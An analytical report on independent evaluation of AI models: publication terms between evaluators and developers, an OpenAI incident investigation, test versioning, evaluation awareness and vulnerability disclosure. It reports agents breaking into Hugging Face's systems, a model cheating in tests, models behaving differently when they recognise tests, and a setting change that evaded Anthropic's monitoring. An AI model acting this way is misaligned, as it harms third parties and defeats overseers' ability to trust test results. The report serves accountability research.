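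METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It set "a relatively high bar" for pushing back on redactions and contested only some of them. It also left out some unflattering claims, which it described as "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR said it stood by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations.

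Omitting claims is the least troubling of these concessions, because a careful evaluator should leave out any claim that it can't defend and doesn't need, whoever it might embarrass. But METR mentioned the omissions as an effect of its relationships with the companies, which suggests that it might have included some of the claims without those relationships. Omitting supporting details is more troubling, because METR considered them interesting and readers who disagreed with its conclusions might have used them to argue for different ones. One reader commented under METR's announcement that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

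The new terms did not become the standard. In June 2026, about a month later, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with the old note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. This time METR explained the arrangement in more detail. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review. It could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information that had since become public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

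An informal understanding between an evaluator and a developer is least reliable when they disagree about what to publish. The three reports that OpenAI had to approve were all broadly reassuring about the gravest risks. OpenAI did let METR publish some unwelcome facts, including that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in METR's tests more often than any public model tested with the same harness, which is evidence that the company's staff were not removing everything unfavourable. But it doesn't show what they would have done if METR had concluded that the model was too dangerous to release. In that case, the company's lawyers would have relied on the contract rather than the informal understanding.

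### Six days at OpenAI

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research then investigated on OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000.

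On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal describing the investigation it would have liked. The Decoder reported that METR wanted AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones studied in more depth, ideally by independent researchers, who would ask what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it.

METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrower scope than METR had proposed. They settled on seven questions, six of which closely resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. These questions allowed the investigators to describe in detail what the agents had done. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour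 had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation and planned repairs, so the investigators could say little about OpenAI's performance.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. METR's evidence supported 13 July as the date the agents lost access to Hugging Face. The scope excluded checking OpenAI's reason for the start date and examining related events that OpenAI had described from before and after the period. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had locked the model away after the incident.

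The original plan allowed the investigators two days on the premises. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and after reading it, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. Their second report noted that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again and supplied a much fuller set. The number of agent records they could study grew from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI deserves credit for this. Its response also suggests that the right to describe gaps in the evidence gives an evaluator some bargaining power, because a developer that expects a gap to be made public has a reason to fill it.

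OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report had contained more than a hundred extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only thirty to be quoted directly in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. METR also noted in the text where OpenAI had removed an explanation of how the main model was trained and used. These marks are better than a single statement at the front because they show readers which parts of the argument have lost evidence. The report also has a redaction statement, which covers anything important that the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe.

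OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. METR edited the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after receiving the company's comments, whereas it had reported no changes of tone to the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Some of these edits may have improved the report, but readers can't compare the versions. OpenAI also wrote its own account of the incident, partly informed by the investigation, but METR didn't see it before publication or check its claims.

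Critics objected that three people had far too little time and too narrow a brief for such a serious incident. They also complained that the investigators had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read the records. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. In their view, the company got the good publicity of an outside investigation without submitting to a real one. Several critics still praised the investigators for doing what they could under the terms they had.

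METR had conceded much of this before anyone raised it. It wrote that it couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it, but that people could not have read so much material in the time available. It also said it had been "consciously aware" that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future, and that this awareness had affected its judgement while drafting and redacting. It still stood by its substantive conclusions on the questions in scope.

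This reply answers the charge that the findings are false, but not the complaint about the questions that nobody outside OpenAI was allowed to ask, and METR didn't claim that it did. METR's concern about discouraging developers is reasonable while investigations are voluntary, but it creates a bad incentive. When an incident is more serious, a developer can gain more from a gentle report, and an evaluator may be more reluctant to lose the invitation to the next investigation.

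### Terms for permanent evaluators

Charnock and colleagues published their proposal in September 2026, after the OpenAI investigation. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and the authors examined the choices that developers and evaluators still had to make about how that access would work. In their proposal, an embedded assessment gives independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while the evaluators work in its offices.

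Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. It would set out their evidence, the limits of that evidence, and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. They would keep editorial control. The developer could remove narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether the removals mattered to their conclusions. If the two sides couldn't resolve a disagreement, they could publish it alongside the findings. The developer would then announce which recommendations it accepted, with a timetable, and give its reasons for rejecting the others.

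The proposal would also let evaluators escalate a serious finding that the developer ignores, first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The authors hope to add a government body later for the most serious cases, but admit that this will be difficult while developers can refuse to take part. The contract would protect evaluators from legal action over work within the agreed scope and preserve their rights as whistleblowers.

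Access to a board member matters most when the evidence is too sensitive to publish. An evaluator that finds a hole in a company's security can't describe it publicly, but can report it to a board member with the power to get it fixed. At present, evaluators often have to rely on the company's goodwill. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, Anthropic fixed one bug within 24 hours of METR finding it, but METR's public report described no formal procedure in case the company refused.

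The proposal is weakest on enforcement. A narrow right of redaction helps only if someone can stop the developer from applying it too broadly, and publishing a disagreement won't help much if the disputed evidence has to stay secret. A technically competent person trusted by both sides could read the disputed passage and decide whether it fell into one of the agreed categories. The evaluator would still lose some disputes, but the developer would no longer be the one deciding them.

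### Trading freedom for access

Consumer testers don't face these problems. Stiftung Warentest buys its washing machines in shops, so it signs nothing with the manufacturer and can print any verdict its evidence supports. The nearest equivalent in AI is to test a public model through an ordinary account, as METR did for some of the results it published in November 2026. The evaluator still has to accept the developer's terms of service but doesn't need its approval for the conclusions.

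In exchange for that freedom, the evaluator sees only what a customer sees, and can miss flaws that are visible from inside the company. METR found one such flaw during three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By changing a single setting, METR could relabel an agent's activity so that the monitoring missed it entirely. An outsider could not have found this flaw from a customer account, and METR described some of the vulnerabilities it found as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

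Evaluators with privileged access can still publish criticism. In May 2026, METR published a review concluding that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Developers also don't always demand more control in return for deeper access. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had more non-public information and more editorial independence than in its earlier engagements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it mainly used the model remotely and received updated answers to some of the same questions, yet OpenAI had to approve the text. If the need to protect secrets explained the approval clause, the *Frontier Risk Report* should have had one too.

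The difference probably lies in the order of the work. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, the companies approved individual facts before METR wrote its public argument, and had no veto over how METR interpreted them. This protects a developer's secrets nearly as well as a veto does, without letting the developer block a conclusion it dislikes. A company can still withhold a fact that a conclusion needs, but the evaluator can then state the conclusion and tell readers that the evidence is missing, which it can't do if the developer controls the whole text.

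An evaluator should be more willing to let the developer withhold facts than control its conclusions. It can let the developer redact broadly if it keeps the right to describe the terms, mark each redaction and say whether the redactions matter. It should be much more reluctant to accept a veto over publication or a ban on disclosing that it withdrew, since either can hide from the public that anything went wrong. METR defends working under OpenAI's approval as a way to develop testing methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship, and that compromise may be reasonable in early pilots. But a developer can't fairly cite a report as proof that outsiders have checked its safety if it could legally have stopped them from publishing the opposite conclusion.

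## Obtaining the system and deciding whether to announce the test

A developer that knows a test is coming can change what the evaluator will measure. Sharing the findings before publication doesn't carry this risk, because the evaluator already has its data, and it lets the developer point out mistakes. An evaluator can therefore keep its test secret and still show the developer the results before publishing them.

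### Why consumer testers buy in shops

Stiftung Warentest anonymously buys the products it tests so that manufacturers can't pick out an unusually good unit for it. If a manufacturer objects that the evaluator tested the wrong system, the evaluator can also reply that it bought a unit the manufacturer had put on sale.

Buying anonymously doesn't help if the manufacturer temporarily improves everything on the shelves. A spokeswoman for the foundation said some makers of detergent and food improved their formulas before a test and changed them back after the results came out, according to The Local's *Firms 'tweak formulas temporarily for ratings'*. Holger Brackemann, who directed the foundation's analysis division, said orange juice had also been a cause for concern. The foundation bought genuine products, but later customers got worse ones that still carried the good rating. The article includes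 no company names or figures, so it is evidence that the problem existed but doesn't show how common it was.

The foundation responded by giving vaguer notice. It could hardly keep its plans entirely secret, because industry representatives sit on the advisory council that can veto those plans. It began to say only that it was preparing to test juices, without saying which kind. A company that wanted to prepare would then have to improve all its juices, which costs more than improving one.

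Germany's federation of consumer organisations wanted more frequent tests and random sampling, partly because many producers were still citing ratings from 2008. Testers could also buy the product again some months after publishing and repeat the most important measurements. This would show if the manufacturer had changed the recipe back, even if it had learned about the original test.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

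Volkswagen didn't need advance notice of emissions tests, because its cars could detect them. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), explains that software in certain diesel cars turned the full emissions controls on only during emissions testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Yacobucci recounts in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (2015) that neither Volkswagen's required checks on cars already sold nor EPA's own laboratory tests revealed a problem.

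Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, used portable equipment to measure three diesel vehicles on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation. They drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the three were also tested at the California regulator's laboratory, so the engineers could compare each car's emissions on the road with its emissions in the laboratory. A BMW diesel in the study met its emissions targets, which made it hard to blame the road test or diesel technology in general.

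Volkswagen first told regulators that a software problem had caused the high emissions and that a voluntary recall would fix it. It admitted the truth in September 2015, about sixteen months after the date on the engineers' report, when regulators demanded an explanation (CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). The road tests had shown a large gap between laboratory and road emissions, but not its cause. An AI evaluator that finds a similar gap should report its size and not allege intent until somebody has inspected the system.

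### Llama 4 Maverick

An AI evaluator usually tests whatever version of a model the developer serves. Most leading models run on computers that the developer or a hosting company controls, and the evaluator sends requests over the internet and gets text back. The developer can change the model between requests. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download the model and keep an unchanging copy. Yet the best-known case of a leaderboard testing the wrong version involved an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

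The leaderboard was LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rate each model. In April 2025, a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed this was the model Meta had released. They soon noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

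LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Several older models beat the released version when LMArena tested it.

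Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions and that the one LMArena tested was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. The weak rule gave Meta a defence. LMArena had measured a real model accurately, but most readers wanted to know about a different one.

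### Testing many variants and publishing one

Shortly afterwards, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the leaderboard had a wider problem, because a company could test many variants, release the one with the best score, and leave the other scores unpublished. They combined records of two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the site in the month before Llama 4 came out. The leaderboard also did not guarantee that the listed version matched the one available to customers.

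Choosing the best of many scores inflates a rating even when no variant is better than the others. Each rating depends partly on luck, such as which visitors voted. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and luck gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points above the true value. A competitor that tests only one variant will, on average, get a rating equal to its true value.

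LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this effect was small and temporary. New votes arrive after a model's release and dilute the lucky ones. LMArena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as more votes came in. It objected that a figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

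LMArena also denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the leaderboard at the time, had published rules that let providers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw. LMArena said that any provider could use this service. In 2025 it had helped Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked, test nine unreleased models, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had disclosed that they began investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so its employees had a stake in the criticism, though this doesn't affect the count of 27 variants.

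LMArena's argument about new votes is convincing when a high score came from luck, but not when it came from tuning. If a company releases a variant tuned to please voters, new voters will keep liking it. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Willison objected that LMArena's reply skipped the most interesting point, that the site gave companies an incentive to game the ranking and hid information about how well they were doing.

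Private tests may also give companies practice material. Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of data from the leaderboard and raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result might not carry over to human votes. This objection is fair, but a company that sees users' requests before release still knows more about the test than one that doesn't.

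The site, now called Arena, tightened its rules after the paper appeared. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Under a policy updated on 30 April (Arena, 2026), a company whose model gets a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must provide access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until the site can retest it.

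The new policy addresses the Maverick problem, but companies can still choose among variants. Arena says that providers test different numbers of models under codenames and that only models that meet the conditions for release get a public score. Singh and colleagues wanted permanent publication of every score and a strict limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. A smaller reform would be to print beside each score how many variants the company tested. Readers could then make some allowance for the selection, while companies kept their failed experiments private.

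### One name, several systems

Even without special versions, a model's name doesn't fully identify what an evaluator tested. Several companies may host the same open-weight model on different equipment and with different limits. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) ran the same 128 office tasks two days apart on identical weights hosted by two companies. The model scored 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave.

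The researchers, who work for the software company Iterate.ai, later found limits at both hosts that had nothing to do with the model's abilities. DeepInfra accepted at most four images in a request, and some tasks needed thirteen. CoreWeave advertised answers of up to 262,144 tokens but cut them off at 32,768. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but a model can't complete a task when the host rejects the request. They found no published benchmark in which a host's limits had been counted as the model's failures, but added that leaderboards don't keep the records needed to detect such a mistake.

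The settings also matter, because users of many models can choose how much the model reasons before answering, and a host may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. Stenstrom and colleagues therefore identify a tested system by its model version, host, precision, reasoning setting and limits, together with its tools, required output format and harness. An evaluator should also record the test date, because a developer can later update the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the name customers see, and the results may not apply to the updated product.

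### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can make a system behave differently under test than in use, even when every file and setting is the same. A language model may recognise a test without anyone having intended it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

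A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. Anthropic's own audits used a stricter measure, which counted a transcript only if evidence from inside the model linked its awareness to a concrete choice. By that measure, Mythos 5.2 showed awareness in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a pseudonymous writer, complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to decide how far to discount a good result. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

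Two studies from November 2026 measured how announcing a test affects a model's behaviour, with different results. The first, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* by peralice (2026), used an environment that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without that sentence and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison covers one environment.

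*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. This may partly explain the Fable result, because the added sentence mentioned both a test and its subject, agents' behaviour. Evaluators therefore can't assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer.

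Buying access anonymously can keep the developer from recognising the evaluator, but the model may still recognise the test. The closest equivalent of driving a Volkswagen on the road is to study how a model behaves in real use, and the developer holds most records of that use. Hsu and Arnesen could make their comparison because they work at OpenAI. An outside evaluator with privileged access should ask for a similar comparison, with suitable protection for users' privacy. Without one, the evaluator should describe how the model behaved in the test and be cautious about predicting its behaviour elsewhere.

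### Choosing between a customer account and a supplied model

The evaluator should choose its form of access to suit the claim it wants to make. If the claim concerns what customers get, such as how often a chatbot gives false medical advice, the evaluator should pay for an ordinary account and not announce the test. It should use the settings customers normally use and, for an open-weight model, name the host. Before testing, it should check the terms of service. Stenstrom and colleagues had to withhold the name of a third host because its terms prohibit benchmarking.

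Getting a model from the developer makes sense when the version available to customers doesn't give the evaluator what it needs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists three disadvantages of testing only the commercial product. Safeguards can hide a model's full capabilities, limits on the number of requests can leave too little data for a reliable result, and the test comes too late to prevent a harmful release. A developer can supply an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. It may also let the evaluator examine the model's internal calculations or train it further. To get this access, the evaluator has to tell the developer at least that it is testing, but it can keep its tasks private.

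Whenever a developer releases a public product based on the model it supplied, the evaluator should compare the two. It can pick some of its original tasks at random, without telling the developer which, and run them again through an ordinary account. It should keep the same harness, reasoning setting and token budget. If the supplied model had no safeguards, the evaluator should expect more refusals from the public one and count them separately from failures.

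The evaluator needs a sample large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the supplied model completes 60% of its tasks and the public one 50%. With 50 separate tasks per model, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. With 500 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and chance becomes a poor explanation. Using the same tasks for both models usually gives a more precise comparison. The evaluator should decide before the second run how large a difference would make it withdraw or qualify its original claim.

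For a supplied model, the developer should confirm the following in writing before the test starts:

- the exact version, and whether it is identical to the one on sale or planned for release;
- any differences in hidden instructions, safety filters, reasoning settings or limits on requests;
- whether the evaluator's account receives different treatment from a customer's;
- how many variants the developer considered for this test, and how it chose the one supplied;
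- that it will report any change during the test, and how long the tested version will stay available.

The developer may not know which version will be final when testing begins, so it should repeat the first confirmation at release. The evaluator can't check every answer, and some may be wrong, but a written statement is much harder to reinterpret later than a label such as "Experimental". If the developer declines to answer a question, the evaluator can say so in its report and limit its claims to the version it tested.

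### What secrecy costs

An evaluator that doesn't tell the developer about a test gets only the access a customer has. It can't ask for a higher limit on requests, a version without safeguards or the full reasoning records, and it can't test an unreleased model. Giving notice doesn't guarantee good access either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

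Secrecy also leads to avoidable mistakes. A wrong setting or an unnoticed limit can ruin a test. DeepInfra's limit on images might have done so if the researchers hadn't investigated, and the host could have explained the limit in one email.

The evaluator can often ask technical questions without revealing what it plans to test. It might ask every developer in a comparison for the same list of limits and recommended settings, well before it chooses a date. Like Stiftung Warentest, it can also give only vague notice, naming a broad subject such as the safety of AI agents but not the tasks or the week of the test.

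It is usually best to test a public model before talking to its developer. The evaluator runs the complete test through an ordinary account and saves the results. It then tells the developer about the setup, asks about possible mistakes and runs the test again with any corrections, perhaps including a harness that the developer recommends. If the score improves, the evaluator should publish both results and explain what changed. The developer might have altered the model after learning about the test, so the second run should include some new tasks. A third, smaller run a few months later, again without notice, would show whether the improvement had lasted.

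## Reporting a dangerous flaw and setting a deadline

Some findings, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, could hurt people if an evaluator published them immediately. Software security researchers handle such findings through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means keeping the details private while someone works on a fix.

### From private report to publication

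The finder starts by writing to the software's maker, or vendor, usually at an address the vendor keeps for security reports. A good report identifies the version with the flaw, explains how to reproduce the problem and describes what an attacker could do with it. It also gives the date the finder intends to publish. The vendor acknowledges the report, and its engineers reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a fix. Finders often help with the fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, often suggests a patch. The team reports several cases in which a vendor's first attempt was incomplete or created another flaw (Google Project Zero, 2019).

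Once users can install the fix, the vendor publishes a notice urging them to update, and the finder publishes the technical details. The notice normally credits the finder by name. Credit costs the vendor no money, and it gives finders a public record of their work and a reason to report the next flaw privately.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can go to a coordinator, an outside body that contacts vendors on a finder's behalf. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. If the coordinator gets no answer either, the finder publishes on the announced date, so that users can at least protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the vulnerable feature.

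### The main rules

The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors should receive reports of flaws and publish notices about them. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors should investigate and repair the flaws in between. Neither sets the number of days a vendor has to repair a flaw, which is what finders and vendors argue about most.

By default, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a patch. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to an established technical standard.

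Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update. Suppose the team reports a flaw on 1 January 2027:

| Fix reaches users | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| 10 February (day 40) | 12 March (day 70) |
| 22 March (day 80) | 21 April (day 110) |
| 11 April (day 100), with an extension | 1 May (day 120) |
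| No fix | 1 April (day 90) |

Under its *90+30 policy*, Google Project Zero extends a vendor's 90-day deadline for fixing a flaw by up to 14 days, but only if the vendor commits to releasing the fix within the extension. Project Zero still publishes the flaw no later than day 120, so if the fix comes out on day 100, users have 20 days to update instead of 30. If a vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes it immediately, along with its own assessment of the vendor's reasons. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days to fix it, with a possible extension of three.

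Google Project Zero seldom makes exceptions to these rules. It lists ten among 2,103 cases, the longest for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors that the team kept private for 216 days. Applying the rules consistently protects the finder as well as the public. A vendor that misses the deadline has little reason to complain that Project Zero chose the date to embarrass it, because every other vendor gets the same 90 days.

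### Naming the product within a week

In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing a short notice about a week after each report, listing the vendor, the product, the report date, and the deadline. Tim Willis, who announced the change, explained that a fix often passes through several companies before it reaches users' devices. For example, a chip designer may fix its software months before the phone makers that use the chip add the fix to their phones. He called this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hoped that early notices would prompt phone makers to ask the chip designer about the fix.

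Reactions differed. Lee Barney, a security consultant quoted in iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, was pleased. The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings", according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

One objection is that the notices help attackers. Willis replied that they contain no technical details and nothing that the team believes would materially help anyone find the flaw. This is convincing for a single notice about a large product, but less so as notices accumulate. On 3 November 2026 the public list showed 30 reports of unfixed flaws in Apple's image-handling software, which gives an attacker a good idea of where to look.

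Willis also conceded that the notices bring unwelcome attention to vendors that deliver fixes directly to their own users. The early warning does little good in those cases, because no other company has to pass the fix on. He said that such vendors accounted for a minority of the team's reports, and that having one simple rule for everybody was worth some inconvenience to them. They may no longer be a minority. Apple, which delivers most of its software to users itself, accounted for 33 of the 44 reports that were open and not yet due in November 2026.

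The same list, kept by Google Project Zero, shows how vendors responded to the reports filed in 2026. They had closed 57, half of them within 42 days. Only three took longer than 90 days, and the slowest took 101. These figures make vendors look slightly faster than they are, because the slowest cases are still open. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix. One concerned Samsung, and the other five concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android system, including two that dated from 17 March. The team deserves credit for listing its employer's failures, which also show that public notice doesn't guarantee a fix, even from Google itself.

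The list can't show whether the notices achieved their purpose, because the date on which the first user's device is known to have received the fix is listed as "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

### Evidence that deadlines work

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Google Project Zero reports that under its deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time, including those fixed within an extension. One vendor responded 40% faster over a seven-year period, and another doubled how often it released security updates.

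These are the team's own figures, and it had no comparison group, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons, such as better tools or more customers asking about security. Google is also a powerful company whose reports are hard to ignore. The team acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other people's reports.

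An independent study supports this. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the flaw was public. They also responded faster to more severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than makers of closed software.

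The study was observational, and flaws that become public early may differ from those that stay secret, perhaps because they are easier to find and fix. Statistical adjustments can't remove every such difference. The study also measured the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work by threatening publication. Nor does a faster patch prove that fewer people were harmed, since attackers read the same announcements. The evidence is good enough to justify setting a deadline, but it does little to show whether 45 days is better than 90.

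### Shorter deadlines in 2027

AI has weakened the case for long deadlines. AI companies now use their models to find flaws in other people's software and report them under policies like Project Zero's. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. If Anthropic gets no reply to a report, it will turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic reasons that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so nobody can expect it to stay private for months. Models also help engineers write fixes faster.

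Anthropic allows more time for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical specification. It also admits that shorter deadlines put more pressure on software maintainers, many of whom work in their spare time, and promises to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports at once. The new deadlines don't cover flaws that an AI has found and no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to those.

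Anthropic hadn't kept to its old 90-day deadline either. It was still holding serious reports that had passed it, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. There may have been good reasons in each case, but a vendor that sees deadlines pass without publication will take the next one less seriously.

The new policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other companies' products. An evaluator that finds a serious flaw in Claude could reasonably ask Anthropic to accept the same 30-day period.

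### Reporting flaws in AI systems

*Position* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a paper by experts in security, machine learning, law and policy, argues that flaw reporting for AI systems lags far behind that in software security, and makes three proposals.

They want a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of engagement for what researchers may do while testing. A standard form would help developers reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. For a language model, the form should identify the tested system as fully as any evaluation would, and state how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. A program with a flaw usually fails the same way every time, but a model may refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply on the tenth, so a developer that tries the request once may conclude that the report is wrong.

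They also want developers to run broad disclosure programmes. These would borrow from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security holes, and would include a legal safe harbour for researchers. Breadth matters because many of the worst AI flaws are not security holes in the usual sense. For example, if a tester found that a chatbot encourages users with eating disorders to fast, a programme limited to break-ins would reject the report because nobody had broken into anything.

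Finally, they propose shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it may affect, because many flaws, including jailbreaks, work on several companies' systems.

These proposals would help evaluators get a usable report to the right people. They don't specify how long evaluators should wait before publishing or how much they should publish. Software security has rules for both, but those rules need some changes before they can be applied to AI.

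### When there is nothing to patch

An engineer can often repair a program by changing a few lines of code and then confirm that the attack no longer works. No single line of code makes a language model answer a dangerous request, so the developer can instead train the model further, add a filter that checks requests and answers, or ban accounts that use the attack. Any of these may stop the exact wording in the report but not a reworded version, and a stricter filter will also block some legitimate questions.

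The evaluator and developer should agree in advance on what will count as a fix. The evaluator might prepare 50 variations of the attack, keep them from the developer, and try them after the change. Even if all 50 fail, the flaw may remain, because by the usual 95% standard up to about 6% of similar variations could still work. This is still much better evidence than retesting the original wording, since the developer may have blocked only that wording.

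Outsiders also find it harder to check the repair. Security researchers can compare a program before and after an update to see what the vendor changed, but when a developer changes a model that runs on its own computers, outsiders see only the model's answers. The evaluator has to rerun the test, and perhaps again a few months later, because further training could undo the improvement.

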